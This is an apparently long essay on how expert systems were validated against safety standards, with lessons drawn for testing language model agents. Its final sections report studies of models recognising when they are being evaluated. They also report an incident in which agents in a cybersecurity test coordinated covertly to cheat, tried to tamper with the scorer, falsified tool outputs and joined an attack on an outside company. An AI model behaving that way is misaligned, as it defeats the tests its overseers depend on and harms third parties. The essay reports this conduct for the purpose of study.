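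The shop from the earlier sections could introduce its agent in similar steps. At first the agent would only propose refunds, and staff would decide each case without seeing the proposal, so that neither influenced the other. Next the agent would pay small refunds itself for a random share of customers, and the shop would compare complaints and incorrect payments in those cases with those in cases handled by staff. The shop should count both for several weeks after each decision, because a customer misled about the return period may not find out until the shop refuses the returned jacket. Once the agent works alone, no employee sees the conversations, so the shop has to keep checking a random sample of them against the order records.

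## What developers reported about their own validation

Few expert systems got as much scrutiny as MYCIN or MMU FDIR. For the rest, much of the evidence about validation comes from their developers.

Around 1990, a team from NASA and IBM surveyed people who built or used expert systems, because NASA expected to rely heavily on such systems on its planned Space Station Freedom. In *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program* (V&V means verification and validation), Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert report replies from 70 people on about 60 projects. Developers made up 93% of the respondents, and only about five respondents were users. Most of the systems diagnosed faults, mainly in aerospace. Respondents described 70% of the systems as operational and the rest as prototypes.

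| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The system had no documented requirements | 52% |
| It was less accurate than they had expected | 75% |
| It was less accurate than the human expert | 62% |
| Its accuracy was below 90% | 39% |
| The team used functional tests | 66% |
| The expert checked the knowledge base | 59% |
| The team used structural tests | 44% |
| Working out test coverage was a problem | 63% |
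| Validating the knowledge was a problem | 60% |
| The system was at least as reliable as typical conventional software | 96% of those with an opinion |

The surveyed developers spent an average of 24% of development on checking the system, which would be about five and a half person-months on an average project of 23. But about half the projects had no written requirements to test against, and for each checking method in the survey, at least one project used no other. In the Savoie experiment, the best single tool found only 39% of the planted faults.

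The near-unanimous confidence in reliability is hard to reconcile with the answers on accuracy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 71% (75% + 96% − 100%) thought their system was less accurate than expected and also at least as reliable as conventional software. A person could consistently believe both, because a program that never crashes is reliable in one sense even if a fifth of its answers are wrong.

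Expectations had also been high, with 79% of respondents expecting the system to be at least as accurate as its expert. French, Culbert and Hamilton admit in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation* that they could not tell whether the systems were poor or the expectations unrealistic.

### What "structural testing" meant

Structural testing was reported by 44% of respondents, which surprised the survey team because researchers thought it was hard to apply to a rule base. Follow-up interviews showed that some projects measured what percentage of their rules ran during testing. Many others just wrote cases that they hoped would cover all the rules, or the important ones, and never measured whether they had. Apparently no project tried to cover interactions between rules.

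Testing rules one at a time can miss contradictions that depend on a chain of rules, like the one in the section on logical checks. A tester who looks only for one rule's conclusion can mark that rule as passed without noticing that the system also concluded the opposite.

Some developers said that stricter structural testing would take too much effort and slow them down. According to French and colleagues, many developers did not know the existing techniques for measuring coverage, and many were experts in their own subject with little programming experience. The trouble with coverage that 63% reported therefore reflected a gap in their training as well as a real difficulty with rule bases.

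### Prototypes with users

The survey team asked whether each system was a prototype or operational, and some respondents could not choose. One answered, "it is just a prototype but we have many users". Some teams built a prototype, "certified" it and then called it operational. Others recognized the danger of people relying on a prototype by accident and took steps to prevent it.

Prototypes easily turned into products because expert system development had no clear point at which exploration stopped. Many interviewees associated written requirements with traditional software management, in which each stage must be finished and approved before the next begins. Some thought that applying this approach to expert systems would be disastrous. A few teams wrote the requirements after the prototype and then tested the system against them. This is better than having no requirements, but any mistake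 in the prototype that everyone has come to accept will also be in the requirements.

Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, writes that undisciplined incremental development usually results in undocumented code that nobody can validate. Lydiard blames the systems' complexity and the way people built them more than the technology.

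French and colleagues found that among NASA's flight controllers, the same person was usually the expert, the developer and the user. The controllers skipped inspections as too expensive and saw requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend". One of their programs, the Bus Loss Smart System, helped them analyse electrical faults on the Space Shuttle. Its developers ran scripted simulations and tested it on about ten special cases. They considered testing finished once it passed all of those cases. Even if they had drawn the cases at random from real use, ten passes would have been compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

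### Inspection in business systems

Business developers used inspection more than any other method, according to Preece, who cites Daniel O'Leary's 1991 survey of expert system developers. Preece also calls inspection arguably the least reliable method, because it amounts to proofreading and the experts who do it do not know the programming language.

O'Keefe and O'Leary, however, cite the same survey as evidence that test cases seemed to be the dominant method for "systematic validation". Both accounts could be right if most developers read through the rules and those who went further usually ran cases. O'Leary's involvement gives the test-case account some extra weight, so the survey only weakly supports the claim that business developers mostly relied on reading.

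O'Keefe and O'Leary also doubted that checking individual rules was worth much. They expected a system's problems to come more often from missing rules and unforeseen interactions, which are easy to overlook when reading the rules.

### A course that few students had used

NASA and IBM responded to their survey by developing a four-day workshop that summarised more than fifty checking methods. *Expert system verification and validation study*, a report on the work, records five workshops in one contract period, which included case studies for practice. The organisers contacted a small sample of students several weeks after each course. The most common answer, by far, was that they had not yet had a chance to use what they had learned.

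The organisers then worked directly with two NASA projects. They helped the Bus Loss team draft requirements, including competency requirements of the kind Rushby had proposed, and persuaded it to plan a statistical test that would count errors by severity. Formal testing had not begun when the organisers left, and the team did not seem to follow the approach afterwards as well as they had hoped. The other project was meant to turn space station prototypes into operational tools, but the station's design changed so much that no prototype reached the stage where anyone would assess its correctness.

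French and colleagues call the results "moderately successful at best". They had only six to eight months. Teaching the methods was easier than getting the teams to keep using them, because the projects had no enforced development process and nobody could require it.

### How far to trust the answers

Some of the survey's answers are more believable than others. Developers know whether a requirements document exists and gain nothing by denying it, so the 52% figure is fairly believable. Reports that a system is worse than its expert are also more believable because they are unflattering to the developers who make them. The 96% figure is weaker evidence, since it is a favourable judgement by people with a stake in the answer.

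The accuracy figures are the respondents' own estimates, and a team without requirements may never have settled which cases to count or who decides what is correct. Someone who remembers mainly the difficult cases will underestimate the system's accuracy, and someone who never learns of its mistakes will overestimate it. The five users rated the systems' accuracy lower than developers did, but they are too few to show whether users in general would. Fewer than half the respondents gave any information about the systems' use, and Kelley and colleagues suspected that real use was much lower than the replies suggested.

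O'Keefe and O'Leary distinguish the builder's risk, that a sound system is rejected, from the user's risk, that a faulty one is accepted. Rejection can delay or end the builder's project, while a faulty medical system can kill a patient. A high user's risk was tolerable for R1/XCON because the people it replaced had not done the job well either. O'Keefe and O'Leary compare letting developers carry out the only validation to letting the "fox guard the henhouse", because developers have a reason to favour acceptance.

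The respondents were not a random sample of expert system developers. Most of their systems were fairly small, ran separately from larger software and did not control anything directly. The survey is good evidence that weak validation was common in NASA's part of the field, but it cannot establish any system's error rate or show that the systems would have failed a proper test.

### Agent developers in 2025

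Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues ran a similar study of language model agents between April and November 2025, reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They collected 306 survey responses, focused on the 86 about systems in production or pilot use, and conducted 20 in-depth case studies through interviews.

Every survey question was optional, and only 31 of the 86 answered the one about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method. Even in a random sample, 31 answers would leave a wide margin of error:

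1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26/31) ≈ 0.15

The true share could then plausibly lie anywhere from 59% to 89%. Pan and colleagues recruited people through Berkeley events, an online course and professional networks, so this sample was not random. They also set out to study successful deployments, so abandoned agents are mostly missing. They present their results as evidence of how developers work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

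Many of the findings would have been familiar to the NASA team. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams did not use a benchmark and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work. Seven of the interviewed teams had incomplete test coverage and depended on expert review while they built test sets. Six of the 20 systems were still pilots, though they already served real users.

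"Human evaluation" is as loose a term as "structural testing" was. It can mean a specialist writing reference answers during development or an employee approving the agent's suggestion during a busy shift. The specialist's answers give the team a test it can repeat after every change. The employee's approval may prevent a mistake, but the team can use approvals to measure the error rate only if somebody records the decisions and checks whether they were right.

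Teams do better at keeping tight limits on their agents. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Six interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, and three ran them in sandboxes, which are copies of a system where mistakes do no damage. One agent investigates faults in live computer systems and proposes fixes for engineers to carry out. Such limits reduce the harm a wrong answer can do, but they don't measure how often the answers are wrong.

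Some teams also keep measuring after release. A language model scores its confidence in each answer, and experts review the low-confidence answers. People also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This sample matters most because it can expose mistakes the judging model missed. Kelley and colleagues describe nothing similar for expert systems.

### What companies disclose about safety tests

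Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled a public database of agents, *The AI Agent Index*, and found that companies published plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety. The second edition covers fewer agents in more depth, so comparing the two editions would not give a reliable trend.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. It found published capability benchmark scores for nine.

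A company may have run a test even if the index has no entry for it. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and wrote "none found" when they could not confirm that something was absent. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Like the NASA survey, the index is better evidence of missing documentation than of bad performance.

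Some companies publish much more than others. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one each. Four agents had a system card (a published report on a system's abilities, risks and tests) that covered the agent itself. Most of the others run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose safety reports do not include tests of the tools and permissions that another company adds. The best of these documents improve on the 96% figure because outsiders can read and criticise what the company tested.

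Platforms that businesses use to build their own agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty. Their developers tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for example, reports a penetration test of its Breeze agents but gives no method or results. Such a test checks whether someone can break into a system, so even a perfect result would not show whether the agent misleads customers about how long they have to return a product.

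A shop that buys its agent from such a platform should ask the supplier how many conversations it tested, who chose and judged them, how many failed, and which version of the model was running. If the supplier cannot answer, the shop will have to run the tests itself.

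## Why expert systems could not satisfy safety standards

On railways and in chemical plants, where a computer's mistake could kill someone, a written standard usually sets out the evidence that the supplier must produce, and an assessor checks it. For nearly all expert systems, there is no record that anyone applied such a standard. Most validation of expert systems was weak, but that does not show that they failed one.

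### Rejected, unproven or never assessed

A system can perform badly, it can lack the evidence a standard requires, or its owners may never have it assessed against one. Some systems fit more than one of these descriptions.

| Situation | Documented cases |
|---|---|
| An assessor rejected the system under a safety standard | None known |
| Tests or users exposed serious weaknesses | At least four: MMU FDIR, R1, INTERNIST-I and the [PI] sleep-monitoring aid |
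| The required evidence did not exist | About 30 of the 60 or so systems in NASA's survey, which had no written requirements |
| Nobody submitted the system to a safety standard | MYCIN and probably most others, though nobody counted them |
| An authority approved the system for safety-critical use | At least one: ELEKTRA, for railway signalling |

Of the four systems with serious weaknesses, only R1 was in routine use at the time, and its mistakes delayed computer orders without endangering anyone. IEC 61508, the best-known general safety standard for programmable equipment, did not exist until 1998, two decades after the MYCIN team retired its infectious disease rules. There were earlier standards, including five American military ones for software that Rushby listed in 1988. Even so, an assessment might not have produced a clear verdict. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software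 Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) complained of requirements too imprecise to test objectively whether a product met them.

The clearest counterexample is ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking that Alcatel Austria began developing in 1985. An interlocking stops a signaller from sending two trains onto the same track. In ELEKTRA, one channel works out the commands for signals and points. A second channel, a rule-based expert system, checks each command against the railway's safety rules, and the command takes effect only if both channels agree. The first installation entered service in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995.

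ELEKTRA's rule base was built for an easier task than MYCIN's. It applied a railway's established rules instead of a specialist's intuition, and it only had to recognise unsafe commands, much like the program that checks whether AALPS's loading plans keep an aircraft in trim. ELEKTRA's approval shows that if-then rules did not in themselves disqualify a system, though other expert systems might not have passed.

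### What a safety standard requires

Under IEC 61508, engineers begin with a hazard analysis, a list of the ways the equipment could hurt people and how likely each one is. They then assign each serious hazard to a safety function, such as opening a boiler's valve before the pressure gets too high. The team writes down exactly what the function must do, traces each requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it, and measures how much of the program the tests run. Independent people check the work. After any change, the team works out what the change could affect and repeats the relevant checks.

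Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably it must work. The grade depends on the function's chance of failing when needed or, if it works continuously, on its rate of dangerous failures.

| SIL | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
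| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose the boiler reaches a dangerous pressure once every 10 years, and its owner will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail at most this often:

tolerable explosions per year / dangerous pressures per year = (1/20,000) / (1/10) = 1/2,000

That puts the valve's safety function in SIL 3. A SIL therefore applies to one function in one setting. Asking for MYCIN's SIL makes no sense without saying which hazard MYCIN is supposed to prevent.

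Engineers can calculate how often a valve will wear out, but not how often a programmer will make a design mistake. The standard therefore rates the methods used to develop software. The following ratings come from IEC (1997), a pre-publication text of the standard's software part.

| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
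| Structural testing | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Fault seeding | No rating | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Formal proof | No rating | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Revalidating the whole system after a change | No rating | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

A team has to justify omitting a highly recommended method. Expert system researchers had tried all of these methods by the mid-1990s, but few development teams used more than one or two. Revalidating XCON would have been a heavy burden because its builders constantly changed its rules.

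A component can also qualify through its record in service. The standard's catalogue of techniques, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), gives the number of runs needed. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes 300 runs, which matches the 3/n bound. Showing with 99.9% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes 690,000. The component also needs at least a year of service without a safety-related failure, and its specification must not have changed. Nobody could show that a program with no written specification met this last condition, however long it had run.

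### Fifty rules for a space station

NASA's planned Space Station Freedom had its own rules for verifying and validating software, written for conventional programs. Besides surveying developers, Kelley and colleagues reviewed the station's documents to find out which of these rules an expert system could meet. They found 93 technical requirements and merged similar ones, which left 50. For each, they considered its purpose, whether it made sense for an expert system, and whether projects at the time satisfied it.

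Twenty-seven of the requirements were so general, or applied so early in a project, that the type of software made no difference. Existing processes could satisfy another seven. The remaining 16 were uniquely difficult or impossible for expert systems to satisfy.

Four of the 16 assumed that a project would finish its requirements, design and code in that order. The rules for controlling changes, for instance, required so much documentation for each release that a team constantly revising its rule base would struggle to keep up. Five more assumed detailed written system requirements, which expert system projects did not normally produce. One of these required developers to verify quality requirements, but nobody had a well-understood way to measure the quality of an expert system.

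The last seven had separate causes:

- **Modules.** There was no clear way to decide which rules belonged together as a unit.
- **Tracing requirements to code.** Without modules, a team would have to trace each requirement to individual rules, which was too laborious.
- **Path coverage.** The possible sequences of rules were hard to identify.
- **Response time.** It was hard to predict how long a program would take when nobody had written out its steps in order.
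- **Maintainability.** It was unclear what made an expert system easy to maintain.
- **Bought-in components.** Rule languages had no common standard comparable to the one for Ada, a conventional programming language.
- **Independent checking.** The checkers relied on the expert whose knowledge they were supposed to check.

Nine of the 16 problems came from how teams worked and what they wrote down. Only about four, those involving modules, tracing, paths and response time, came mainly from the rule format. Some of these were more tractable than they look. For example, Rushby and Crow mapped the paths through part of MMU FDIR.

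The count treats all 50 requirements as equally important, although a single unmet one can block approval. It also rests on the team's reading of the documents, because nobody assessed a finished expert system against all 50. Still, an expert system that met 34 of them would have had far more evidence to support it than most systems in the survey.

Kelley and colleagues advised NASA to adapt its existing standards instead of writing separate ones for expert systems. Most of the rules would have been the same. It can also be hard to tell where the expert system ends and the conventional software begins, and a project may switch from one to the other. With separate standards, MMU FDIR would have moved from one set to the other when Rushby and Crow rewrote it in BASIC.

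### When the only judge supplied the rules

Rushby notes that buyers of mission-critical software often insist that a group unconnected with the developers verify and validate it. Such a group can compare conventional software with its specification, but for many expert systems the nearest thing to a specification was what one specialist knew. More effort would therefore not have solved the problem of checking these systems independently.

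An outsider without the specialist's knowledge can look for contradictions and crashes but can't tell whether a rule is true. The specialist can, but is not independent. Suppose a rule base has ten rules that the engineer copied down wrongly and ten that accurately record the specialist's own mistaken beliefs. On rereading, the specialist may catch all ten copying errors but will approve all ten mistaken beliefs.

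A second specialist could catch some of those mistaken beliefs, if one exists and has the time. But the two may disagree even when neither is wrong. MYCIN's judges agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, so a single outside reviewer might have rejected much of its good advice.

Kelley and colleagues wrote only that independent checking "may not be feasible", and in some fields it was feasible. For example, MYCIN's third study recruited eight specialists from other institutions, and engineers working on satellite power supplies could test a system's answers with a simulator. Independent checking was hardest where few people had the expertise and nobody could compare their answers with later events.

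### Nobody required it, so nobody learned how

In 1987, C. J. R. Green and M. M. Keyes described a vicious circle. Developers did not validate expert systems because nobody required it, so nobody learned how, and nobody required it because nobody knew how to do it.

Gilstrap's *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems* explains that the first version of a development method from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center left verification and validation for later. The method recommended written requirements but did not insist on them, and suggested waiting until the team had settled the main uncertainties, usually after a field trial. Each of these steps could seem reasonable. Gilstrap proposed making requirements compulsory, but only for highly critical projects.

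Gilstrap expected standards to replace Goddard's guidelines eventually, but thought the field had too little experience to write them yet and that strict rules might slow the technology's development. This concern was fair, but projects that did not have to validate their systems were unlikely to produce the missing experience.

An outside authority could demand safety evidence before anyone had a standard way to produce it. Railway signalling already had such authorities, and ELEKTRA's developers had to design a system that those authorities would accept. But most expert systems only advised a doctor, an engineer or a salesperson, who remained responsible for the decision. If their owners did not treat the advice as a safety function, safety standards did not apply to it.

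### What IEC 61508 advises about AI

IEC 61508 contains one entry on AI, which readers often take as a general warning. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises it as advice against using AI at any level above SIL 1. The levels are correct, since the entry has no rating at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A team may still go against a "not recommended" rating, but it must justify its choice to the assessor.

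The entry's full name, however, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It appears in a table about software architecture, with other ways of handling faults in a running system, such as restoring an earlier state. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes AI programs that predict faults, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision. It suggests deriving their rules from the specification and refers readers to a 1989 textbook on expert systems. The entry was evidently written with rule-based programs in mind.

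On this narrower reading, the entry covers an expert system that repairs a reactor's control software during operation, but not one that recommends antibiotics or a neural network that recognises pedestrians. The mention of "supervisory actions" could support a wider reading. But a German standards body, in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, judged that IEC 61508 had "no usable information" on how to deal with AI. That judgement would be hard to explain if the standard had a general rule against AI. A system outside the entry's scope must still meet the standard's other requirements.

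The catalogue does not explain the poor rating, and even describes the technique as potentially very efficient. One clue is that it cross-references a warning that safety systems should normally discard faulty data instead of trying to correct it. Another is that the next entry, on systems that rearrange themselves after a failure, has identical ratings. Both techniques change a system while it is running, so the version in control may not be the one that was tested.

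The same table recommends a safety bag at SIL 2 to 4, which is an independent monitor that checks whether the main computer's actions are safe, but not whether they are correct. ELEKTRA's second channel works this way. Although IEC 61508 discouraged one use of expert systems, the safety bag came from another use of them, and the standard's only reference for the technique is a 1986 conference paper about using AI methods to improve software safety.

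### Railways, reactors and roads

The European railway standard EN 50128 mentioned AI only for fault correction. Its successor, EN 50716, published in 2023, has a broader entry called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The new standard makes no recommendation for or against these techniques in software with no safety integrity level (SIL), but is more restrictive for software that has one.

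The nuclear and highway industries instead published guidance specifically for expert systems. The nuclear guidelines came from the same SAIC project as the trial of automated checkers and appeared in eight volumes in 1995. In a handbook produced at about the same time, the US Federal Highway Administration taught engineers to divide a large rule base into parts small enough to check thoroughly.

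Both documents explained how to validate an expert system, but as guidance they did not require anyone to do so. Green and Keyes had found both the method and the requirement missing. By the time the documents appeared, many of the commercial systems that Gill followed up had already fallen out of use.

### Weighing the causes

Missing specifications are the explanation with the most direct evidence. Gilstrap calls them the main problem, and five of the 16 difficult Space Station requirements depended on them. But specifications were missing partly because no one insisted on them. NASA's Bus Loss team drafted requirements once outsiders helped, and many other teams could probably have done the same.

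The way expert systems were developed was also a problem. Rushby quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who complained that builders added a rule whenever they found a case the old rules did not handle, and ended up with programs whose behaviour was "poorly understood and hard to predict". Careless revision was at fault more than revision itself, since newer safety guidance accepts step-by-step development as long as the team repeats its validation after each step.

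The rule format was a smaller obstacle. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) considers software based on symbolic AI, which includes expert systems, mostly suitable for standard verification and validation. COVER's results support this for rules without certainty factors. The format would have mattered most at SIL 3 and 4, where the standard puts more weight on structural testing and proof.

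Lack of demand best explains why so few expert systems were assessed, and missing requirements best explain why most would have done badly in an assessment. These explanations can't be fully separated, because some owners may have avoided critical uses because they knew they lacked evidence. Rushby wrote in 1988 that without compelling evidence, such software "will not—and should not—be used" in many circumstances where it could help.

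### Where a language model fits

Ladkin's favourable view of symbolic AI does not extend to software trained by machine learning, whose internal structure nobody can analyse in the way that IEC 61508 expects. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, tries to deal with this by sorting the parts of an AI system into three classes:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are sufficient.
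- **Class II:** existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough.
- **Class III:** no known methods reduce the risk enough.

One product can contain components from all three classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, but the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. By the same reasoning, an agent's permission checks belong in Class I, and its language model probably belongs in Class III for any open-ended task, since nobody can list the situations it must handle. IET, the British engineering institution, concludes in a set of webinar slides that safety for Class III has to come from outside the AI.

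TR 5469 also grades how the AI is used. The most demanding level covers AI that makes decisions within the safety function. The least demanding covers AI that engineers have isolated so that it can't affect the safety function, and existing standards are sufficient for this level whatever the AI's class. The levels between them cover AI used in diagnosis or development, and AI that affects safety only indirectly.

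Suppose a hospital agent sets the dose on a drug pump, and a separate limiter blocks any dose above a safe maximum. The agent is no longer part of the safety function, but it still affects safety because it determines how often the limiter has to act. If the limiter fails to block one in 1,000 dangerous doses and the agent requests one a year, an overdose gets through about once in 1,000 years. If the agent requests one every day, an overdose gets through about every 2.7 years. The hospital therefore has to measure the agent's error rate even with a good limiter. The limiter would also allow the wrong drug or a dose that is too low, so the hospital needs another safeguard against those errors.

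Missing specifications are still a problem. An annex in *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the ISO/IEC report, gives the example of a car that must detect all pedestrians. Although the requirement sounds clear, somebody has to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. The annex otherwise describes many of IEC 61508's methods as applicable to AI, including functional testing and impact analysis. It says formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system and that the entry on AI fault correction is under review.

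TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, though Ladkin observes that courts may treat it as the profession's view of good practice. He also argues that its description of AI, in which software consults a model to make a prediction, does not fit a flight controller that issues commands and reacts to their effects. Ladkin was not writing about language models, but his objection may also apply to agents, which act and then respond to what their actions have changed.

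Railway engineers have been more cautious. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to EN 50716 circulated for comment in April, adds explanations without relaxing any requirement. It lists four problems that neither existing techniques nor those under development can confidently solve:

- making sure the training data are accurate and cover enough situations
- verifying trained software whose structure nobody can read
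- establishing that the software has learned the right function
- dealing with deliberate attacks and with patterns that do not reflect real causes

Expert systems had a milder form of the third problem, and a missing rule resembles a gap in the training data. The second problem is new, because people could read an expert system's rules. The draft also says that its entry on AI applies to software that runs the railway, not directly to tools that help engineers write code. If such a tool depends on a model that keeps changing, the team should record the version and consider keeping a local copy. This is difficult when the supplier replaces its model every few months.

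### Safety cases

IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) says that the methods used to build AI differ so much from those in conventional standards that developers need "alternative safety arguments". Such an argument is usually written as a safety case, a structured explanation, backed by evidence, of why a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have written safety cases for decades.

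For the drug pump, the main claim might be that the agent will not cause a fatal overdose. That claim depends on three others: the limiter works, the agent has no other way to change the dose, and the patient's recorded weight is right. Each needs its own evidence, such as tests, a review of the agent's permissions or a second weighing. If the three claims are independent and the hospital is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 86% sure of all three (0.95³). Writing the argument out makes it easier to see which claim needs more support.

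*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or other credible AI systems vouch for it. MYCIN's builders could have relied on the first argument, because the program only printed advice and couldn't give anyone a drug. That argument gets weaker as models improve and gain more tools, so developers depend more on controls and on evidence of how the model behaves.

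A safety case suits a language model better than a list of methods designed for hand-written code. But the developer chooses the argument, and may not look very hard for its flaws, so independent review is even more important than under a conventional standard.

### Independent assessors

IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent as the potential harm increases. For a minor hazard, a person who did not work on the project may be enough, while the most serious hazards require a separate organisation. Outside evaluators of language models have usually had much less access than a company's own staff.

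Outside evaluation can still help with two of the problems that expert systems had. Unlike the lone expert, outside evaluators are not judging their own work. If their organisation specialises in evaluation, experience can also build up across companies instead of being lost when a project ends. However, the 2025 AI Agent Index found no public information about outside testing for most agents.

An evaluator who works at a developer's invitation also has less power than an assessor under a safety standard. A railway authority can refuse to let a system run, but an invited evaluator can only report a bad result unless the developer has agreed to give them more authority. A critical report might still embarrass a company into delaying a release.

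A developer can also reject its own model, but if it writes the standard, runs the tests and judges the result, it can relax the standard before the next model. Publishing a fixed threshold and each model's score would let outsiders check whether a later model met the threshold that an earlier one missed.

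## Agents that recognise or interfere with their tests

A published threshold is useful only if a model's test score predicts how the model will behave after release. Every method in the earlier sections assumes that a system given the same inputs behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption was safe for nearly all expert systems, but it is doubtful for language model agents.

### Why a rule base could not recognise a test

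MYCIN received only the answers that users typed, so it did not change its behaviour when it was being tested. It ran the same rules on the same answers, whether they came from an old hospital chart or a current patient. Tests of expert systems could still mislead, because evaluators chose easy cases or because real users typed the wrong things.

A programmer could have written a rule for an expert system to detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained ordinary software that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. A reviewer could have found such a rule in an expert system by reading the rule base.

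A language model can learn what tests look like without anyone programming it to, because its training text includes descriptions of benchmarks and safety tests. An agent also receives far more information than MYCIN's 65 or so attributes. File names, dates, email addresses and the wording of a request can all differ between a test and real work. For example, a shop might test its agent with an order from "Jane Test" for exactly $600 and a payment tool that always responds instantly.

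The assumption may still technically hold, since the same weights and the same text give practically the same probabilities, but testers can't easily reproduce the text an agent would see in use. An agent that responds to the difference may behave better in a test than in use, or worse if it treats the people in the test as imaginary.

An agent that behaves better in tests undermines the statistics for clean results. Suppose it recognises a share s of the tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about real use, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate becomes:

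p ≈ 3/((1 − s)n)

If the shop reads 3,000 clean test conversations but the agent recognised 90% of them as tests, the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the agent recognised all of them, the tests give no bound.

### How often models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, had a 0.83 chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

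That study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked. Evaluators also need to find out whether models do so unprompted, for example by checking their written reasoning for mentions of being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

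A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic therefore examines its models' internal calculations during automated audits, as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading those calculations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a definite choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

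These figures can't be combined into a trend, because each counts something different. They also don't show how recognising a test affects an agent's behaviour, which matters most to a buyer. An agent that recognised every test but behaved the same regardless could still be tested perfectly well. As cheema points out, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

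### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with an automatic scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research found in about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

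The investigators reviewed the reasons agents had written for joining the attack. The most common was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. The agents already had the answers, but they mistakenly believed the scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated. They spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and some tried to falsify the records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false tool outputs, although the ones the investigators saw were all trials that were easy to notice.

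An expert system such as R1 could not recognise or interfere with its tests, because it had no means of finding out how its developers judged its performance. An agent could pass an ExploitGym task by solving it, copying the answer or misleading the scorer, and adding more tasks would not have helped to show which it had done.

The investigation covered one week and was limited to the agents' behaviour. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and only about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt also reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can interfere with a test on a large scale, but not good evidence of how often released agents do so.

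### A replayed attack

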